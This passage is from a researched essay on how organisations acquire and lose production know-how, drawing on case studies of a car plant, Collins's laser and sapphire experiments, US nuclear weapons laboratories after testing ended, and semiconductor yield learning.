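According to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers works, each team wrote its problems on a whiteboard, and managers came round about every two weeks to decide with the team what to fix. They might move the tools at a workstation or change the order of operations. By the time the second shift arrived, the plant had built many of the first shift's discoveries into the line.

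Other results support this. Stations that produced many defects on one shift tended to produce many on the other, even though the two shifts had different workers. Absences one standard deviation above normal raised defects by only about a seventh of a standard deviation.

The researchers cannot rule out that the second-shift workers picked up some tacit knowledge during their week of watching. But that alone would have made them at most as good as the first shift, and they did better. A whiteboard can also record only problems that somebody can put into words. Car assembly is probably an unusually easy place to turn a worker's knowledge into a better layout, because managers have divided it into hundreds of short, standard tasks.

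The knowledge was also fairly specific to the car. When the plant introduced a second version on the same platform, its defects started high and took four weeks to fall to the level of the first. A third version still had about 16 defects per car at the end of the year, twice as many as the other two. While the plant was starting production of the third version, defects on the first version rose by almost 30 percent, apparently because the people who fixed problems were busy elsewhere.

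### Forgetting

If factories lose know-how over time, they have to keep producing to maintain their productivity. Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle looks like an example. Mishina reports that labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944, then rose to 21,357 that December as Boeing cut production. But Boeing was also converting the plant to make a larger bomber, which could have disrupted the work even if workers had forgotten nothing.

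Earlier studies of the Liberty ships had found substantial forgetting. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better archival data and estimated much lower rates, possibly zero. Lanier Benkard's 2000 study of the Lockheed TriStar airliner is a standard reference for substantial forgetting, but Lafond and colleagues list it among the studies whose results became unstable when the researcher added a time trend.

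Levitt and colleagues estimated that the car plant lost 3 to 7 percent of its accumulated experience each week. At that rate, only 3 to 20 percent of the original stock would remain after a 45-week production year without new output. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the plant kept most of its knowledge in its tools and routines, which do not fade that quickly. The model with forgetting also fits the data hardly any better than one with a simple time trend, so the estimate deserves little weight.

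### What set the pace

The initial investment took about a year. The War Department ordered 512 of a new version of the B-17 in July 1940, and Boeing delivered the first five in September 1941, although it had been building earlier versions for years. Similarly, the Maritime Commission's vice-chairman told Congress in 1942 that a new shipyard needed about a year before it was "really producing". The government could build many yards at once, but this did not shorten the time each one needed.

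After that, the factories needed volume, which also took time to build up. Boeing took ten months from those first deliveries to reach 100 bombers a month, ten more to reach 200, and another ten to reach its peak of 362. The car plant increased its cumulative output a hundredfold in eight weeks, but it started with a finished line and belonged to an experienced company. Even there, managers who visited each team every two weeks could make only three or four rounds before the second shift began. More cars would have revealed problems sooner, but the plant would not necessarily have fixed them any faster.

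Lafond and colleagues attribute roughly equal shares of the improvement to production experience and to the passage of time. A factory could not have sped up the share due to time by making more. Some of that share probably came from ideas developed elsewhere, so a better supply of ideas might have made it happen sooner.

Better ideas would have helped less with the wait for equipment. The shipyards planned from the start to prefabricate large sections, the most important idea in the programme. But they still built much of the first ships piece by piece on the slipways, because the cranes and workshops were not ready.

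## Copying a laser and a sapphire measurement from other laboratories

The car plant built much of what it learned into its production line, where a second shift could use it straight away. A laboratory that wants to copy another's experiment often has only a published article to start from. The sociologist Harry Collins studied two groups of physicists in this position. One was trying to build a new kind of laser around 1970, and the other to repeat a Russian sapphire measurement in the late 1990s.

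### The TEA laser

TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric". The laser uses carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure because a gas laser can give more power at higher pressure. But an electric discharge through dense gas tends to collapse into a narrow arc instead of exciting the gas evenly. The inventors used pulses too short for an arc to form, and ran the discharge across the beam rather than along it, which kept the voltage manageable.

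A Canadian defence laboratory had the laser working in early 1968, but the design stayed secret for two years. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, calls this laboratory Origin and disguises the others too. When the news came out in January 1970, nobody else had got this kind of laser to work above about half an atmosphere. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000. Someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days, and the more complex version might take several weeks.

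In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories (two government, five university) that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He asked at each one for the names of others, then checked for gaps with a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searches of grant applications and citations. These checks turned up no new names. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five North American laboratories, about who had learned what from whom. It was easy to tell who had succeeded, because the beam was strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke, as he recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

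### What it took to build one

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The first journal article, published in June 1970, did not give enough detail to build one. A member of Origin told him that an article always contains "enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it.

So some of these failures show only that the authors withheld information. A later article gave much more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. One American laboratory still phoned the authors before following it, and changed the material of the electrodes as a result. Collins later wrote, in a passage that Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge* quotes, that scientists failed even with papers this detailed unless they had spent time with people who had built a working laser.

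Every laboratory that passed on the skill had a working laser of its own. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both failed. Two cases are not many, but they fit his other findings.

Laboratories often failed to build a working laser even after visiting a successful builder, and had to phone or go back. One British group made what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up.

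The builders often did not know what made their lasers work. For example, a laser would not work if the wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode was too long, because of the wire's inductance (its resistance to a rapid change in current). Physics Today reports that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the wire too long. But someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

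Another laboratory struggled with the shape of the electrodes. It had been given equations for the curve and the impression that it had to machine the metal very precisely, which it never managed to do. Meanwhile, a second British laboratory had shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both sets of electrodes worked well. Collins estimates that collaboration would have saved the first laboratory perhaps six months and £2,000.

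The British laboratories hardly helped each other, except for one government laboratory that was so far ahead that it had nothing to fear from the universities. Most saw the others as competitors. They rarely refused a visit, but they might answer questions without volunteering anything. One scientist said he told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven laboratories, eight did not know of each other's work on the laser, and they still did not get in touch after Collins told them.

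### The quality factor of sapphire

The second case concerns how long a crystal rings after something sets it vibrating. Physicists express this as its quality factor, Q. For a crystal that vibrates f times a second, the time the vibration takes to fall to half its size is

t = Q · ln 2 / (π · f)

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that a team at Moscow State University under Vladimir Braginsky had been claiming Q values of up to 400 million for sapphire for about 20 years. The small crystals in these experiments vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so at that Q the vibration takes about 37 minutes to halve. Collins mentions ringing times of tens of years, which must be a slip at this frequency. The highest Q achieved outside Moscow was about 50 million, at which the vibration halves in less than five minutes.

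The number mattered to physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors. These detectors bounce laser light off heavy mirrors, and a mirror made from a high-Q material adds less noise. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match the Russian figure and failed.

To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field and uses a laser to watch the vibration die away. The thread, the clamp that holds it and any remaining air drain energy from the crystal, which makes Q look lower than it is, and very little can make it look higher. A low result in Glasgow was therefore weak evidence against a high one in Moscow, but some Western scientists still did not know how far to trust the Moscow group, and they suspected that the Russians had special crystals developed for the military.

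### What changed when people visited

In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value, but the Glasgow physicists became convinced that the Russian results were real, because they had seen how carefully Checkhov worked.

Checkhov left a piece of sapphire with the Glasgow group. Over three weeks they tried 20 ways of hanging it and never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. They still trusted him. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and after some 90 hours in the laboratory over a week, he and the group measured a Q of over 100 million. A crystal grown in America gave a similar result, so the high Q did not depend on using Russian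 crystals. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Checkhov worked differently in several ways:

- He kept making tiny adjustments for days before he believed a result. The Glasgow group had been inclined to accept a value once several runs agreed.
- He cut the pumping time before each run from about two and a half hours to half that, because a rougher vacuum was good enough for trial runs.
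- He hung the crystal on a very short thread, which made it less likely that the thread would vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy.
- He used fine Chinese silk where Glasgow had used steel piano wire, and greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

The shorter pumping time reduces the cycle time. If pumping were the only step, a 90-hour week would have room for 36 runs at the old pace and 72 at the new one.

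The Glasgow group changed the thread, its length, the pumping and the crystal as well as the grease. Nobody tested these changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The poor crystal also means that missing skill cannot explain all of Glasgow's failures between the visits. The grease has become the most famous part of the story, and the Nature editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) presents it as the solution to the mystery, although the group also got results with shop-bought lard.

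### Kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that pass through personal contact:

| Kind | Why it is missing from the article | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it secret, or the journal has no room | A rougher vacuum is good enough for trial runs |
| Mismatched salience | The expert does not realise that the learner needs to hear it, and the learner does not know to ask | The thread should be very short |
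| Ostensive | People can show it but cannot put it into words | How much grease to leave on the thread |
| Unrecognised | The expert does it without knowing that it is important | The short wire in the laser |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | People do not know how they do it | Forming correct sentences in one's native language |

These kinds overlap. Collins puts the greasing under three of them, and the vacuum and the length of the thread could each go under either of the first two. He found no example of the last kind in the sapphire case, because both groups already had the general skills of a physicist.

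In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins replaced the five kinds with three. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort, and includes most of what the laser builders and the Glasgow group were missing. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge depends on living in a society. For instance, a cyclist in traffic has to know how to make eye contact with drivers, which is done differently in Amsterdam and Delhi.

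The physician Stephen Henry, who reviewed the book for the Polanyi Society, explains that Collins thought people could in principle make the first two explicit, but never the third. Polanyi had given a formula for staying upright on a bicycle:

r ∝ v² / α

The cyclist should steer into a curve whose radius grows with the square of the speed and shrinks as the angle of imbalance grows. No human can ride by following this rule, but Collins suggested that a robot with faster reactions might. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that we would learn nothing from the robot's success about what the cyclist knows. That is a fair point about knowledge, but people in a laboratory mostly care whether the work gets done, and if a machine can do it, they don't have to train anyone.

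Collective tacit knowledge is the most disputed kind. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn from one another, not that a group holds knowledge of its own. His example of forming sentences is also less convincing now. In 2001 he wrote that people can pass on this ability only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models have since learned to write fluently from text, although nobody has written out the rules they follow. However, neither of his physics cases depends on collective tacit knowledge, so rejecting the idea would not affect them much.

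### The economists' reply

The economists Cowan, David and Foray offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to tacit knowledge in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000). They argued that much so-called tacit knowledge is merely unrecorded, because recording it costs money and nobody has had enough reason to pay. Kimble reports in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* that they also complained the term had become "unproductively amorphous".

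This reply works well for concealed knowledge. It also works for much ostensive knowledge, because the cost of recording it changes. Steinmueller (2022), in *Economics of knowledge codification*, points out that the boundary between tacit and codified knowledge moves as recording technology improves. For example, the *Journal of Visualized Experiments* has scientists film their techniques. A film could show roughly how much grease to leave on a thread, though perhaps not how it feels.

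Mismatched salience is harder to judge. In hindsight, a single sentence about banister rail would have been easy to write and would have saved six months, but the source laboratory did not know its visitors needed it. An experiment has too many details for anyone to write them all down. The designers of the factory robot had the same trouble with the colour of the circuit boards.

The Russians had published some of the relevant details. Braginsky's book, available in English since 1985, mentions pork fat at the point where the thread touches the crystal, and one of its diagrams shows a very short thread. Collins remarks that a reader could easily take the diagram as schematic. Readers need background knowledge to interpret a document, and if another document supplies it, they need background knowledge for that one too. Kimble credits this argument to Paul Duguid.

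The reply fails for unrecognised knowledge, because nobody can pay an expert to record something the expert has not noticed. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* doubts that the short wire counts as knowledge, since the builders were copying a working design. Either way, more writing would not have revealed that inductance mattered. Somebody had to work that out through theory or further experiments. The reply also fails for somatic knowledge, at least in people, because reading about a skill does not train the hands.

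The economists are therefore probably right about a good part of what these physicists lacked, but they can explain much less when a technique is so new that its inventors do not understand it.

Collins partly accepts their point, since he proposes an easy form of recording. Experimenters could report how many attempts an experiment took at first and how many it takes now. In his made-up example, the first success took 165 runs over 17 months, and later successes take about seven runs of two hours each. Readers would still not know the technique, but they would know not to give up after a week of failure.

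### How far the cases generalise

Two studies by one sociologist cannot show how common these problems are. Collins warned that his laser builders were not typical of science and probably illustrated his argument unusually well. The field was new, so none had learned the necessary skills as students, and the work involved apparatus rather than theory. He also had no comparison group, and the laboratories that arranged visits may have been keener or better equipped than those that relied on articles.

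But a capable group can sometimes rediscover a technique instead of learning it from someone else. In July 1999, a month after Glasgow's success, an Australian group said it had independently matched the Russian results using tungsten wire. Grimbledon (the leading British laser laboratory) and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin with the more complex laser.

Laboratories also need less contact with each other as a technique becomes established. Two Canadian firms were soon manufacturing TEA lasers, and a British laboratory that had failed to build its own bought one. The evidence is therefore most relevant to new experimental techniques, and much less to established ones that a laboratory can buy as a working instrument.

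These cases were easy in one respect, though, because everyone could recognise success. When Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves in the 1960s, physicists who failed to repeat his result could not tell whether they lacked his skill or he was wrong. They could not settle this by repeating the experiment, because they disagreed about what a correct result would look like.

### What the delay cost

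Laboratories without the know-how to build the laser often lost months. An experienced builder needed days or weeks, but the laboratory with the electrode problem lost about half a year, and some groups never succeeded.

Collins attributes only some of the often-cited 20-year delay in repeating the sapphire measurement to tacit knowledge. The Cold War kept the Russian and Western groups apart, and he does not say how many of those years the Western groups spent trying. Once Glasgow and Moscow began exchanging visits, success took about a year, including some three weeks of working together. This suggests that learning the skill accounted for perhaps a year of the delay, and that distrust, lack of contact and other priorities accounted for the rest. The delay may not have held back the detectors much either, because the Russians later found that sapphire had other properties that made it less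 suitable for mirrors.

Remote contact might replace some travel. The laser builders learned some things by telephone. Collins told Physics Today in 2021 that video meetings work reasonably well among people who already know each other, but he doubted that they could replace meeting in person. His surveys on this were small. The leader of the Glasgow team was sure that somebody had to be in the laboratory.

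Teaching also takes up the time of the few people who have the skill. The leading British laser laboratory became harder to visit as enquiries increased. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and that demands for lectures and conference appearances had stopped his own development work for a whole year.

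## Nuclear weapons laboratories after the end of testing

American nuclear weapons designers could once test a weapon decisively by detonating it, just as anyone who copied the TEA laser could tell at once whether it worked. The United States carried out the last of its 1,030 nuclear tests on 23 September 1992, according to *Good news* (Lendon, 2026). Since then, designers have relied on simulations, smaller experiments and old test records as proxies, which they can no longer check against new nuclear tests. Drug developers also depend on proxies, but they can still run a trial in patients.

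### The "uninvention" argument

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that some of the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons could be lost. Most defence scholars had assumed that the knowledge would always exist, so the weapons could not be uninvented. Building on Collins's work, MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that explicit knowledge survives in libraries, but argued that designers also need tacit knowledge, which dies out if nobody practises it or passes it on. In their view, if all design and production stopped for perhaps two generations, anyone who wanted the weapons back would partly have to reinvent them.

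The end of testing is a much smaller change than that, since the laboratories kept their designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi still thought a test ban would matter, because the laboratories would have to rely more on explicit knowledge, especially computer simulation.

They offered three kinds of evidence. The first is the wartime history of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In a newspaper summary of their argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because the task would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

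The second is a set of interviews with nearly fifty current and retired laboratory staff, who discussed how designers work but not secret designs. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the article, reports that designers predicted the result of each test with large computer programs called codes. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released was within 25 percent of it, and they adjusted the code afterwards. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Between 10 and 30 percent of American tests checked theories and codes rather than a particular weapon.

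Designers had to judge which parts of a computer code to trust. One of them tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook but couldn't. A newcomer with a good background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Younger designers took their simulations to senior colleagues who had been through many tests. The country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and had never had more than eighty.

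The weapons factories had a similar problem. Their documentation had "never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication," according to an account MacKenzie quotes, and workers learned to fill the gaps themselves.

The third kind of evidence is how slowly the ability to design weapons spread. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of an American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and set out to copy it, but needed four years, slightly longer than the original had taken. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in September 1952 with access to Los Alamos's written records but had no successful test until March 1955.

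### Problems with the evidence

MacKenzie and Spinardi point out several weaknesses in their own study. Some designers made their statements as part of a campaign against a test ban, so they had a reason to stress how much they learned from testing. Most interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons, and simpler ones may require much less judgement.

It is hard to tell from other countries' histories how long designing a weapon takes by itself, because nearly all of them also had to produce nuclear material. Livermore did not have to produce material, but it chose not to copy Los Alamos, which partly explains its early failures. The first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, and the two sociologists concede that this counts against a strong version of their argument.

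They also doubt that a long break would erase everything. Later designers would know that the task was possible and could learn some of the skills in related industries. A group that wanted only a crude device might avoid much of the work the established programmes had done.

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) describes a case that comes closer to separating design from the production of material. According to news reports, which Dennis treats cautiously, China gave Pakistan both a design and nuclear material in 1982, and this did little to speed up Pakistan's programme. Dennis concludes that a country without the tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but is unlikely to be stopped. This claim is weaker than the claim that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, and it fits the evidence better.

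Laboratories can sometimes buy a machine instead of learning the skill, as with the TEA laser. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that at first depended on one technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore had begun a more direct test in 1964, three decades before MacKenzie and Spinardi published. It asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) reports that they finished in 1967, after three years of part-time work. A weapons designer eventually told them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima.

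Nautilus concludes that access to nuclear material, rather than know-how, was the limiting factor for a new nuclear power. The experiment is good evidence that a few capable people can work out a basic design without an apprenticeship, which seriously weakens the claim that all of weapons design would have to be reinvented.

However, the three physicists had some expert help. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and experienced designers worked out the result and sent it back through an intermediary. A team without such help would have had to do the experiments itself or trust its own calculations. Nobody built the device, so the verdict on it depended on the judgement of experts who had learned from real tests. The experiment also did not cover production, where much of the tacit knowledge lies.

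### What replaced the tests

In the late 1980s the laboratories insisted that they could not be sure ageing weapons would work unless they kept testing them. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who started fieldwork at Livermore in 1987, describes how this changed. In 1992 a senator attached a testing moratorium to a funding bill that President George H. W. Bush wanted for other reasons. The moratorium allowed up to fifteen more tests, but Hazel O'Leary, energy secretary in the next administration, worried that these would lead back to regular testing.

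In May 1993 O'Leary had the laboratory directors argue their case against three physicists who favoured a ban. The meeting went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon, one director said the laboratories could find a way to keep the weapons reliable without testing if they got the same resources as before.

The Stockpile Stewardship programme, which replaced nuclear testing, paid for some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, the largest laser ever built and several other experimental machines. The laboratories could also continue underground experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. The programme cost $4.5 billion a year at first and over $8 billion by about 2015, though part of the increase was inflation. The director had asked for as much money as testing had received, so the programme was probably not meant to be cheaper than testing.

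Data from old nuclear tests became more valuable once testing ended. Gusterson (2005) describes scientists using modern physics to reinterpret data from the 1950s and 1960s that had been left in filing cabinets. They also had to convert old codes and train newcomers to look after weapons that nobody could test. A change as small as replacing a glue could make a design team nervous.

Designers had always required a new code to reproduce the results of earlier tests before they used it. They can still do this, but the set of results no longer grows. Matching old tests is weaker evidence for a code than correctly predicting a new one, because its authors can adjust the code until it matches. The weapons also change as they age and as the laboratories replace parts, so the old results become less relevant.

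Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer and one of the three physicists at O'Leary's meeting, had proposed limiting this problem by having the factories replace ageing weapons with identical copies of designs that had passed their tests. The laboratories instead let the weapons change during refurbishment and relied on their scientists to judge whether each change was safe. Kidder's approach needs less simulation, but the factories must still be able to make identical weapons decades later.

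### Fogbank

The refurbishment of the W76, a warhead carried on submarines, showed how hard this can be. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the laboratories and factories, had to resume production of a material known as Fogbank. It recognised early on that it "lacked the knowledge, expertise, and facilities" to do so, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditors of the US Congress. The agency made a sensible plan but did not follow it:

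| Plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| Build a new production facility early enough to solve any problems before full production | The facility started about a year late |
| Use an existing pilot plant to test the process in the meantime | The agency did not use the plant as planned |
| Consider developing a substitute material | The agency did not develop one until a late stage |

The first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008, and the agency spent $69 million on the production problems.

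The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the audit reveals terrible management, not the erosion of expertise that press reports claimed. The audit supports much of this. GAO writes that the agency might have avoided the delay and extra cost if it had carried out its plan. The earlier refurbishment of the W87 warhead ran about two years late and more than $300 million over budget, and the auditors largely blamed management for that too.

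But the agency had admitted that it lacked the knowledge and expertise, so the skill was missing as well. The two explanations are compatible, because relearning the process required trials and the agency failed to start them early enough. The audit summary does not give a breakdown of the lost year between relearning and the late building, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the missing skill.

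The same audit describes a second refurbishment, of the B61 bomb. The agency had planned to reuse a material from the old bombs, decided after tests that it couldn't, and never managed to produce a substitute. It stayed on schedule only because some requirements changed, retired bombs supplied more of the original material, and the number of bombs to refurbish fell sharply. Each bomb still cost almost twice as much as planned.

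These cases show a risk in Kidder's proposal, because making an identical copy may require skills that have disappeared. Still, a year's delay and $69 million are small for a programme that costs billions of dollars a year, and the agency regained the ability to produce Fogbank.

### Simulation and the ignition forecasts

Outsiders cannot compare the weapons codes with a new nuclear test. The National Ignition Facility, a large laser built at Livermore under the stewardship programme, is a partial substitute because its scientists predict the results of fusion experiments before running them. Their main goal was ignition, getting more energy out of the fusion reaction than the laser puts in.

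The early predictions were too optimistic. The facility's former director had expected ignition by late 2012. That year the Department of Energy complained in a report that the experiments were not producing the energy the codes predicted, according to the Institute for Advanced Study essay. The facility did not reach ignition until December 2022.

Livermore researchers later reported that a machine-learning model had given the 2022 experiment a more than 70 percent chance of success before it took place. One correct forecast is weak evidence that the model is accurate. If the forecast was 70 percent, the success favours the model over a coin toss by only 0.7 to 0.5, or 1.4 to 1. The forecast also does not show that simulation can replace experiments, because the model relied on simulations that the researchers had corrected with a decade of experimental results from the facility.

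Designers could check the weapons codes against decades of nuclear tests, whereas nobody had achieved ignition with a laser before. Missing the laser ignition goal therefore does not show that the weapons codes are wrong. The codes are probably much more reliable for weapons close to the tested designs than for anything new, which makes simulation a reasonable way to maintain old weapons but a riskier way to design different ones.

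### Training without tests

Gusterson's observations support the view that laboratories rebuild tacit knowledge around new practices, which is more optimistic than MacKenzie and Spinardi's view. During the Cold War, newcomers served their apprenticeship and designers earned their standing through nuclear tests. Livermore has since used simulations and smaller experiments for both purposes. Managers told Gusterson that the reliability of the weapons still depends on expert judgement, and that the laboratories develop and test that judgement through the stewardship programme.

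It is less clear that the new judgement is as good as the old. Designers told Gusterson they were confident because their experiments and codes pointed to the same conclusion and because the designers agreed with one another. But people who learned from the same codes may share the same mistakes. In 1995 a senior designer told him that an inexperienced designer with a code is like a drunk driver who wrongly believes they have excellent judgement.

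The laboratories' own assurances cannot settle this. Within a decade they went from insisting that testing was essential to saying they could manage without it, and their funding depended on the answer both times.

Few designers with test experience can still be working. Someone who started at 25 in 1982 and completed ten years of training just as testing ended would be 69 in 2026. The break in testing has lasted long enough for one generation of designers to replace another, but the uninvention argument also requires design work and training to stop, and they have not. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex. A country would also have to give up the materials and institutions and change what the weapons mean to people.

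### The moratorium in 2026

The American moratorium still seemed to hold in early October 2026, although President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing. A week after his statement, President Putin told his military to prepare for tests of its own. In February 2026 an American official said that US tests would be on an "equal basis" with China and Russia, which the United States accuses of secret low-yield tests (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*).

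China calls the accusation a lie, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found no conclusive evidence of the alleged 2020 test. International monitors did not detect a nuclear test either, but they can only detect explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT. Other countries may have experimental data that the American laboratories lack, but the public evidence is too weak to establish this.

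In March an American official told the Senate that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). He did not rule out a return to underground tests or a particular date for one. In the most recent experiment to make the news, the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to get better at detecting other countries' hidden tests, as Trevithick reported on 1 October in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026).

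## Chip factories: yield, copying and transfer

Chip makers routinely get a delicate process working in a new building, which the nuclear weapons factories found so hard with Fogbank. Chip makers can also measure their success more easily, because they test every chip and count how many work.

Factories make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers by building up patterned layers of insulating and conducting material. One wafer may hold ten to a thousand identical chips. Engineers often work out a new process in a development facility and then transfer it to a factory that makes chips in large numbers.

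### Why yield starts low

*Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) describes a process with several hundred steps. Engineers can adjust about 1,000 variables, such as the temperature and duration of a step, and a similar number of conditions in the factory also affect the result. All of these interact, so a change that helps at one step may hurt at another.

Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery write in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing Industry* (1996) that many of the manufacturing steps depend on art and know-how rather than science. Engineers group related steps into modules, and one manager told the researchers that "every new module will have at least one major problem to solve".

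A chip has to survive every step, so small losses multiply. If each of 300 steps spoils 1 percent of the chips, only 5 percent will work at the end. If each step spoils 0.1 percent, 74 percent will work.

Feedback is also slow, because a wafer takes weeks to pass through the factory and the full test comes only at the end. If a factory starts 500 wafers a week and a fault takes six weeks to show up, 3,000 wafers may have the fault before anyone notices.

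Early in a chip's production, as many as 90 percent of the units may fail, and experience can cut this to below 10 percent, according to Irwin and Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994). Bohn cites one product whose yield rose 14-fold in the two years from its earliest trial production.

### What fewer defects are worth

The simplest model of yield assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random. The share of chips with no defect is then

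Y = e^(−D·A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. Suppose a wafer costs $1,000 to process and has 300 square centimetres of usable area, enough for 300 small chips of 1 square centimetre or 150 large ones of 2.

| Defects per cm² | Yield, small chip | Cost per working small chip | Yield, large chip | Cost per working large chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
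| 2 | 14% | $24.63 | 2% | $364 |
| 1 | 37% | $9.06 | 14% | $49 |
| 0.5 | 61% | $5.50 | 37% | $18 |
| 0.1 | 90% | $3.68 | 82% | $8 |

Halving the defects from 2 to 1 cuts the cost of a small chip by 63 percent and of a large one by 86 percent. Halving them saves much less once defects are rare. Going from 0.2 to 0.1 would make the small chip only about 10 percent cheaper.

Real defects tend to cluster, so several may land on a chip that one would have ruined. For a given average number of defects per chip, this leaves more chips without defects than the formula predicts. The formula is therefore a rough guide, but it explains why early learning is so valuable, especially for large chips.

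Chip makers could avoid some of the early losses by spending longer in development, but prices fall quickly after a new chip comes out. Appleyard and colleagues compared the costs of poor yield and late entry for eight processes that made the same generation of memory chip. They assumed that every wafer cost $1,000, which put the average cost of a chip at $15 before any losses. Poor yield cost one early entrant almost $14 more per chip than it cost the best producer at the time. Even so, entering late generally cost firms more than starting with a poor yield.

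A factory may learn by doing because waiting would be more expensive, even when its engineers could have learned more beforehand. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of rushing because it leaves out how a poorly understood process disrupts other production.

### Experiments in a noisy factory

To test an improvement, engineers usually split a batch of wafers just before the step they want to change, and run half through the old version of the step and half through the new one. They then put the batch back together and compare the two halves' yields at the end. The comparison is difficult because yields vary a lot even when nobody has changed anything.

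Bohn collected wafer-by-wafer yields from five plants and drew repeatedly on the data to simulate experiments comparing a new method with the existing one. Each experiment used 12 wafers for each method, and the engineer adopted the new method if its wafers had the higher yield. After the first year of production, most real improvements raise yield by between 0.5 and 3 percent, which is small compared with the variation between wafers.

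| Plant | Chance of missing a 3 percent improvement | Batches needed to detect a 1 percent improvement nine times out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| A, 3.5 years into production | 18.5% | 41 |
| G, same product as A, not yet approved for full production | 24.5% | 50 |
| A, 1.5 years into production | 36% | 148 |
| C, 1 year into production | 40% | 444 |
| B, age of process unknown | 40.5% | 630 |

Plants B and C were only slightly better at detecting improvements than a coin toss, which would miss half of them. Larger experiments would help, but at 20 batches a week, plant B would have to devote more than 31 weeks of production to detecting a single 1 percent improvement. Plant A in its later years would need about two weeks.

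More ideas would help an engineer little in a plant like B, because she could not tell the good ones from the bad. Ideas with larger effects would help her more, since even in plant B she would detect a 10 percent improvement more than three-quarters of the time. She would also gain from a steadier process, which often requires better maintenance and fewer operator errors rather than new science.

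The data are three decades old, and four of the plants belonged to one company. Bohn's estimates for real experiments may also be too optimistic. The engineer at plant A had picked batches that lost few wafers, and experiments need special handling, which often goes wrong. One person in the industry guessed that factories misprocessed up to a third of experimental batches.

### How much firms learn from each other

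Irwin and Klenow looked at the whole industry rather than individual plants. They had quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, covering seven successive generations of DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. They wanted to know whether a firm learns only from its own production or also from that of its competitors. In simplified form, they measured a firm's experience as

E = own output + s · other firms' output

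where both outputs are cumulative and s is the value of another firm's chip relative to one of the firm's own. If s is 0, firms learn only from themselves. If it is 1, they learn just as much from everyone else.

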